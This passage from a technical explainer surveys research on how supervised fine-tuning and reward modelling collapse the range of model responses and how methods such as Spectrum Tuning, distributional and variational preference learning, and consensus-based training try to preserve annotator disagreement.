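The examples in this experiment all expressed the same preference, so the result shows what happens when the single-target assumption is true of the data. Demonstrations from annotators who disagree might have a different effect. Together with the Olmo 3 results, the experiment suggests that supervised fine-tuning mainly reproduces whatever narrowness the demonstrations contain.

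### Reasoning models and annotator disagreement

Training on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for finding the one right answer, which could make it worse at noticing when people disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate what share of annotators would give an item a certain label, such as "hate speech". They compared models from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning series with ordinary chat models built on the same pretrained models, in sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

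On items that strongly divided annotators, the reasoning models did better than the ordinary chat models in only 18 percent of matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items the results were mixed. Reasoning itself does not seem to be the cause of the weaker results, because prompting the ordinary models to think step by step usually improved their estimates. In 40 cases where the largest reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart disagreed, Ni and colleagues found that the reasoning model's answers were usually based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary model's answers took people's different backgrounds into account.

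Neither the reasoning models nor the chat models did well on the divisive items. The minority's share was always between a third and a half, so answering "50 percent" every time would have been off by at most 17 points. Without worked examples in the prompt, the reasoning models were off by an average of 22 to 26 points, depending on the dataset, and the chat models that used step-by-step reasoning were off by 19 to 24 points.

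The study also does not isolate the effect of training on checkable answers. DeepSeek trained only the largest of these reasoning models that way, and made the smaller ones by fine-tuning other models on the largest model's output. The smaller models may have acquired the tendency to look for one answer through this supervised fine-tuning.

### How Spectrum Tuning works

Spectrum Tuning, the method that Sorensen and colleagues propose, uses the same cross-entropy loss as instruction fine-tuning but arranges the data differently. The data comes from more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys, individual people's ratings, poems and draws from random distributions. Training starts from a pretrained model and works as follows:

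1. Choose a source of responses, such as one annotator, and describe the task in words.
2. Put several of that source's responses after the description, in random order. If a response answers a particular question, include the question before it.
3. Calculate the loss on the responses only, not on the description or the questions.
4. Go through the data once.

If *z* is the description, *x*ₖ the *k*th question and *y*ₖ the response to it, the loss for one sequence is

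−Σₖ log *p*(*y*ₖ | *z*, *x*₁, *y*₁ … *x*ₖ₋₁, *y*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ)

The model predicts the first response from only the description and the question. Suppose the description is "one person's explanations of economic terms" and, again, 60 percent of the writers are detailed, 30 percent terse and 10 percent cautious. As in instruction fine-tuning, the model does best when its probabilities match those shares, so training rewards it for covering the range of responses.

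By the second response, the model has evidence about the writer. Suppose each writer uses their own style 90 percent of the time and each of the other two styles 5 percent of the time. Before seeing any responses, the ideal model gives a terse response a probability of 31 percent. This rises to 80 percent after one terse response and 89 percent after two. Training on the later responses therefore rewards the model for adapting to a writer, but only as fast as the evidence justifies.

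The responses appear in random order so that the model can't use a response's position as a clue, and the model trains on the data only once, which leaves little opportunity to memorize individual responses. The method leaves out the description in a fifth of sequences. In those, it ignores the loss on the first response because nothing before it indicates what kind of text to produce.

The researchers tested this reasoning by changing which responses in each sequence the model was trained on. They asked each model for 100 responses to tasks with many valid answers and counted the distinct valid ones. With only a description in the prompt, models trained with standard Spectrum Tuning produced 37 on average. Training on only the last response in each sequence reduced this to 17, because the model never learned to answer without examples. Training on only the first response gave 38. But when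 the prompt contained three examples and no description, training on only the first response gave 33, compared with 42 for the standard method, so the model had learned less about using examples.

They also trained models in the same format on tasks with a single right answer. From a description alone, these models produced 13 distinct valid responses, compared with 22 for models trained by the same method on the same amount of varied data. This gives some support to the hypothesis about single-answer tasks, but it does not show that such tasks caused the decline in the commercially released models.

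### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Sorensen and colleagues then tested the method on datasets from sources not used in training. Its clearest advantage was producing varied answers from a description alone. The pretrained models varied their answers but gave valid ones less than 20 percent of the time, while the instruction-tuned models usually gave valid answers but repeated them. In 100 attempts, Spectrum Tuning produced between 32 and 41 distinct valid answers, depending on the model, while the better of the two alternatives produced between 6 and 24.

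Models trained with the method also matched the spread of answers in human populations better than the pretrained models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. The instruction-tuned models matched it less well than the pretrained ones in 20 of the 21.

Spectrum Tuning mostly matched the pretrained model at adapting to examples. On multiple-choice questions, it was about as accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons, more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 2. It gave the right answers a higher probability in 14 of the 15. On free text, the two usually tied. Since pretrained models were already good at adapting to examples, the method mainly preserves an ability that ordinary tuning often weakens, while making the model easier to direct with a description.

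The tuned model was less useful as an assistant. Human judges checked responses from versions of Gemma to two sets of open-ended chat prompts. On one set, the version trained with Spectrum Tuning gave more distinct valid responses than either alternative. On the other, it did no better than the pretrained model, partly because it often ignored requirements such as answering in five words. It also scored below instruction-tuned models on general capability tests. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a model may be unable to excel both at chat and at covering the range of acceptable responses, in which case developers would need separate models or a way to combine them.

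### When variety is unwanted

Some of the variety that tuning removes is not worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the narrowing in Olmo 3 remained when they looked only at correct answers. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 percent remained, so training had mostly removed mistakes. In mathematics, between 57 and 64 percent remained, and in tasks that required a particular format, 83 percent. Quality can also improve as variety falls. The Think and Instruct models lost 63 percent of their variety in story writing, but a judge model chose their stories over the pretrained model's more than 97 percent of the time.

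Variety should therefore depend on the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides requests into eight types according to which differences are useful. A request to name a Spanish-speaking country has several right answers, but a request to name the largest has only one. A mathematics problem can have one solution but several methods of reaching it. Responses to a request for a riddle can differ in almost everything. Answers to a factual question, such as why Isaac Newton is famous, can differ in emphasis, but changing the facts would misrepresent history. "Explain inflation" is closest to this last type. A terse, detailed or cautious explanation can be acceptable, but one that defines inflation falsely is not.

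Jain and colleagues have a model classify each request and then ask for the kind of difference that suits it, such as a new method for a mathematics problem. Their approach increased variety in creative tasks while keeping answers consistent where they should be. It works through the prompt, so it needs no further training. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise got more varied metaphors by telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among the responses they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

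The objection is strongest for safety, because even a rare response can do harm. If a model gives usable instructions for making a weapon once in 1,000 attempts, a person who asks 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting them. A developer would want the chance of such a response to be as close to zero as possible, even if some annotators would have answered the request. Spectrum Tuning trains a model on whatever range of responses the data contains, so someone has to remove unacceptable responses before training or block them afterwards.

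A developer can also set the range directly. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses which prompts call for several perspectives and how often each perspective should appear. A judge model identifies the perspective in each response, and training raises the reward while keeping the proportions close to the target. In their experiments, the method improved reward on one value dimension and moved the mix of views on another closer to its target. For "Explain inflation", a developer could raise the share of cautious answers above the 10 percent in the demonstrations, and allow no such variation on questions with one right answer.

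## Combining many comparisons into one reward

A model that learns a wide range of responses from demonstrations can lose that range when developers train it further on comparisons. Cross-entropy loss lets the model divide its probability among several styles, but a reward model gives each response a single number, which merges the annotators' preferences into one ranking.

### From a narrow majority to near certainty

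The Bradley–Terry method links the gap between two scores, *r*_A and *r*_B, to the chance that response A beats response B. If A wins a fraction *P* of the comparisons, the best-fitting gap is

*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

Suppose 60 percent of annotators firmly want the terse explanation of inflation and 40 percent firmly want the detailed one. The terse explanation wins 60 percent of comparisons, so the reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same if every annotator finds the two almost equally good and picks the terse one 60 percent of the time. In the first case, a model that is always terse gives 40 percent of people something they firmly don't want, while in the second it hardly bothers anyone. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the two cases look the same in the data.

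The next step exaggerates the majority's preference. Developers train the language model to raise its score but penalize it for moving away from its starting point. In Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, the solution to this trade-off gives each response *y* a probability proportional to

*p*_start(*y*) × *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

where *p*_start is the starting model's probability and *β* is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model is evenly split and *β* is 0.1, the odds of a terse answer are *e*^(0.41/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The trained model is therefore terse about 98 percent of the time. With *β* at 0.5 it would be terse 69 percent of the time, and only with *β* at 1 would it match the annotators' 60 percent.

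If the starting model gives two responses equal probability, the penalty weight *β* has the same effect as a sampling temperature. But *β* changes the model itself, while a developer can raise the temperature when the model generates text.

### A majority that runs in a circle

Sometimes no set of scores can match the majority's choices. Three annotators might rank the explanations of inflation like this:

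| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terse | Detailed | Cautious |
| 2 | Detailed | Cautious | Terse |
| 3 | Cautious | Terse | Detailed |

Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer terse to detailed, two prefer detailed to cautious, and two prefer cautious to terse. No single set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because terse would have to score higher than detailed, detailed higher than cautious, and cautious higher than terse.

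The Bradley–Terry method resolves this by giving all three explanations the same score. It therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although the annotators actually divide two to one on each. A tie is fair here because the three annotators' positions are symmetrical. However, a developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that people don't care which explanation they get.

### What the scores measure when the annotator is unknown

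*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input. One example is the annotator's identity. Another is the criterion the annotator used, if some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged safety.

With unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the Bradley–Terry method provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives each response's average chance of beating the others. This ranking is often sensible. For example, it matches the ranking by average value to users if opinions about every response vary in the same way around that response's average value.

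Combining comparisons into one reward can go wrong when a response matters a great deal to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80 percent of the total and each lose one unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent each gain 20 units. Users would gain 3.2 units on average from reading about the grant, but responses that mention it lose 80 percent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

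If low-income students gained only 2 units, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, and leaving the information out would be right by that standard. Yet every comparison would be the same in both cases. This illustrates another of the paper's theorems, that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone when context is hidden. One advantage of ignoring the strength of preferences is that a small group with extreme views can't dominate the result.

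The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose three annotators rank a detailed explanation first, a terse one second and a cautious one third, while two others put the terse one first, the detailed one second and the cautious one third. With two points for first place and one for second, the detailed explanation wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer the terse explanation rank the detailed one last instead, the detailed one drops to 6 points and the terse one wins with 7. A paid contractor has little motive to do this, but an organized group of users rating a public chatbot might have one.

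To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. They tested the models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which annotators had judged half the pairs by each criterion. The models' input did not include the criterion. In the version that predicts an average and a spread, differences between responses accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77 percent on the harmlessness data, and 53 percent on the combined data. The drop on the combined data suggests that the input lacked something important.

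The researchers then scored each response by the bottom one percent of its distribution, which penalizes responses that do badly under any one of the hidden criteria. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25 percent of cases, and the best cautious version did so in 13 percent. The cautious version was 66 percent accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 68 percent for the standard model. However, *Diverging Preferences* later found that such models miss many disagreements. A distribution also can't show which users hold which view, only that opinion is divided.

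### Averaging over types of user

Shirali and colleagues instead ask what one model should maximize if it has to serve several types of user. They recommend the average reward across types, because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score that one type of user gives would change neither that type's choices nor which response has the highest average, but it could change which response does best for the worst-off type. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem, and they see no general reason to weight people unequally.

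Their example concerns summaries, with equal numbers of three types of user:

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The short and long summaries have the highest average. But if users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3 percent of the time. Types B and C mildly prefer it to the long one, and types A and C mildly prefer it to the short one. A standard reward model therefore ranks the medium summary first, although nobody strongly wants it. Direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, also ranks it first.

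The ranking also depends on which responses annotators compare. Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to estimate the preferences of different political groups, then calculated how the Borda ranking of the answers would change if some appeared in comparisons more often than others. The ranking could change for 306 questions, about 20 percent, and the top answer could change for 136. Developers usually sample the responses for comparison from a model, so how often the model produces each response can affect which one ranks first, even with unlimited data.

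### What the average requires

Shirali and colleagues prove, for a broad class of ways that people might choose, that anonymous comparisons are not enough to find the average reward. As with demonstrations, it helps to know which judgments came from the same person. In the first inflation example, 60 percent of annotators would choose the terse explanation twice if asked twice. If each annotator instead had a 60 percent chance of choosing it each time, the figure would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. The difference of 24 points measures how much annotators differ from one another. The researchers train a model to predict such pairs of judgments, use it to estimate how much annotators differ, and use that estimate to correct direct preference optimization. The correction is approximate, but it requires only a record of which judgments came from the same person.

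If every type of user labels every pair, a method that uses only the pairs on which all types agree can be consistent, meaning that it reaches the best single model given enough data. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B are *e* raised to the sum of the types' score gaps. Dividing that sum by the number of types gives the average gap.

However, the method discards every pair on which types disagree. In the summary example, the three types would agree on short versus long only 1.8 percent of the time, so the method would discard about 98 percent of those labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons must waste data in this way. A developer can use all the data by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores,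 but this takes more computation and requires knowing each annotator's type.

Researchers tested the consensus method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on real conversations, using judgments from simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A standard reward model ranked pairs in the same order as the true average 89.6 percent of the time, and the consensus method raised this to 93.9 percent. With direct preference optimization, the figure rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. The test avoided the method's main drawback, because the researchers sampled new judgments for each pair until all three types of user agreed. A developer with real annotators would have to pay for the judgments that did not agree.

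### Inferring a separate reward for each user

Another option is to stop looking for a single score. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, keep one reward model but give it an extra input, *z*, which represents the user. This resembles conditioning on a stated preference, except that the method infers *z* from the user's past choices. Training works as follows:

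1. Take several comparisons by one annotator. A language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder, a second network, combines these lists into a probability distribution for *z*. The distribution has an average and a spread, so it can be wide when the evidence is weak.
3. Draw a value of *z* and pass it to the reward model along with a new pair of responses. The reward model gives each response a score, *r*(*y*, *z*).
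4. Adjust both networks so that the scores predict which of the two responses the same annotator chose.

If *D* is the annotator's set of comparisons, training maximizes

E[log *P*(choice | *z*)] − *D*_KL(*q*(*z* | *D*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution for this annotator, *q*, and a standard bell curve, *p*. It discourages the encoder from memorizing details that don't generalize. The method requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but not that person's name, age or nationality.

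Before asking a model to "Explain inflation", a new user might compare a few pairs of responses on other topics. If they choose the shorter response each time, the encoder moves *z* towards the region where it placed similar annotators during training, and the reward model then scores shorter explanations of inflation higher.

Comparisons don't determine the scale of each user's scores, which makes it hard to train one language model for everybody. Scores of 100 and 50 predict the same choice as scores of 50 and 0, and one user's scores can be much more spread out than another's. Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing each score with the response's average probability of beating others for that user. This is also a Borda count, but it uses only one person's preferences, so it doesn't mix people who disagree.

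The table shows how often the reward models predicted simulated users' choices correctly, in percent. "Distributional" is the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues.

| Test | Language model | Bradley–Terry | Distributional | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite pets, disputed pairs only | GPT-2 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| Two types of user | GPT-2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| Two types of user | Llama 2 7B | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |
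| Four types of user | GPT-2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

In the last three tests, each type of user cared about a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and chose whichever response had the higher score for it in an existing dataset. The researchers removed pairs on which all the users agreed or were undecided. With two opposed types, a reward model that ignores the user can do little better than guess on such data. These tests show that the encoder can tell very different users apart, but they exaggerate its benefit for ordinary prompts, where people often agree.

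The method still did better than the alternatives when a quarter of a user's past choices were reversed at random. When half were reversed, the choices contained no information about the user, and accuracy fell to that of the Bradley–Terry method.

### Newer versions of the method

The extra input does not always work. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the encoder often learns to give every user the same *z*, which leaves an ordinary single-reward model with an unused input. A shared *z* removes the penalty in the training objective, and the reward model can still make passable predictions from the text alone.

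In their tests with Llama-3.1-8B and four types of user, variational preference learning predicted 57.1 percent of choices and Bradley–Terry predicted 57.4 percent. With two types, *z* did vary between users, but the two methods were still about equally accurate, at nearly 63 percent. Bradley–Terry scored far higher here than in the earlier study's two-type test, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

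Kim and Kim address the problem by inventing an opposite for each user who reverses each of the user's choices. If *z* contains real information about preferences, it should be very different for the two. Their method trains the encoder to put the two on opposite sides of zero, and adjusts how much the reward model relies on *z*. Accuracy rose to 62.2 percent with four types, about five points above Bradley–Terry, and to 63.7 percent with two types, about one point above. These gains are much smaller than those in the original study.

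*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts the approach to federated learning, in which users' data stays on their devices. Each device estimates its user's *z*.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know which comparisons came from the same annotator. The method represents each option as a list of numbers, subtracts the rejected option from the chosen one, and looks for the main directions in which these differences vary. In a dataset about explanations, one direction might run from brief to long and another from confident to cautious. A new user answers some questions, and the method gives more weight to the directions that best predict the answers.

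This method is consistent with the proof that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward, because it uses the crowd only to find out how people tend to differ and learns each person's preferences from their own answers. It also accepts any number of answers from a new user, whereas variational preference learning needs a fixed number. In the researchers' tests, it predicted choices more accurately than variational preference learning and took less computation to train. But those tests involved simulated driving and robot control, and it may be harder to find a few clear directions in people's preferences about text.

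All these results come from simulated users, whose preferences are far simpler than real ones. Poddar and colleagues said in 2024 that no large, realistic dataset from diverse users existed yet. The Community Alignment dataset now allows a more realistic test.

### Training on feedback from different groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts related to gender. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale. People who saw the same response rated it differently about 85 percent of the time.

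Men had 18 percent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. This is a difference in odds, not in the ratings themselves, though the paper describes it as men rating responses 18 percent less toxic. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27 percent higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44 percent higher odds than white participants.

The researchers then trained seven language models on each group's feedback, using equal amounts of data, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback, and models trained on white participants' feedback scored about 5 points higher than those trained on Black participants' feedback. The groups that rated more generously therefore produced lower-scoring models,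 possibly because generous ratings give a model less information about what to avoid. The differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. Agreement within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so training on one group's feedback still requires combining conflicting preferences.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. The table shows how much each one reduced the toxicity score, relative to the model before training:

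| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating for each response | 0.158 |
| One participant's rating for each response | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53 percent more than using the majority rating, but it also provided about three times as many ratings, which may explain part of the difference. Averaging is a more informative comparison because it leaves one rating per response, as majority voting does. It worked almost as well as keeping all the ratings, which suggests that much of the benefit came from recording how strongly people objected. If two participants rate a response's toxicity 2 out of 5 and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 2 but the average is 3. Requiring full agreement probably did poorly because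 participants seldom all agreed, which left too little data.

Training with a five-point scale likewise reduced toxicity more than training with a yes-or-no scale, by 0.242 compared with 0.198, although the researchers made the yes-or-no version by dropping all neutral ratings. Models trained both to reduce toxicity and to improve emotional awareness reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 for models trained on toxicity alone, and were no better at emotional awareness than models trained for it separately.

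This experiment measures success only by lower toxicity, according to GPT-4o-mini. It shows that information about disagreement can help a model reach a shared goal, but not that the participants who disagreed were each happier with the result.

### Estimating disagreement with a model

When each pair has only one label, a developer can use a model to estimate how much people would disagree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama-3 70B judge each pair ten times and used the results to set a margin, *m*. If the ten judgments are unanimous, *m* is 1. If they divide six to four, *m* is 0.2, and if they divide evenly, it is 0. The loss for a pair is then

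−log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected − *m*)

where σ is the Bradley–Terry function. The reward model has to separate the scores further when the judgments agree, so disputed pairs should end up with smaller gaps.

To test this, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 prompts with several good answers, and stayed at 0.80 on the 44 prompts with a single right answer. The test is small, and the three people were guessing at other people's preferences. The ten judgments also came from one model, Llama, whose uncertainty may not match real disagreement. If Llama consistently chose detailed explanations, it would produce a unanimous vote and a large margin even on a question that divides people.

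### Which compromise?

A developer might object that a shared model has to settle on some compromise, so calling its reward a compromise is no criticism. Shirali and colleagues make a similar case. A model often has no information about who is using it, and on questions of truth or safety a common answer may matter more than individual taste. Developers still have to choose among different compromises, and the summary example shows how far apart these can be. The numbers are the rewards each type of user would get on average:

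| Aim | Summary chosen | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda count (Bradley–Terry) | Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest average reward | Short or long, at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Best result for the worst-off type | Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate reward for each user | Each type's favorite | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Maximizing the average gives types A and B a gamble between their favorite and their least favorite summary, and gives type C nothing. Some people would reasonably prefer the medium summary. The standard method selects it in this case, but only because it narrowly wins the most comparisons, and in the Pell Grant example the same method harms the people with the most at stake. Maximizing the average and the worst-off rule both assume that a reward of 4 means the same for type A as for type B, which comparisons can't establish.

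Separate rewards work best here because the length of a summary affects only its reader, but they don't resolve conflicts over values. Shirali and colleagues regard the choice of rule for combining comparisons as a social and political question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. A developer who pools anonymous comparisons also chooses weights, because annotators who make more comparisons count for more, as do people who write more demonstrations.
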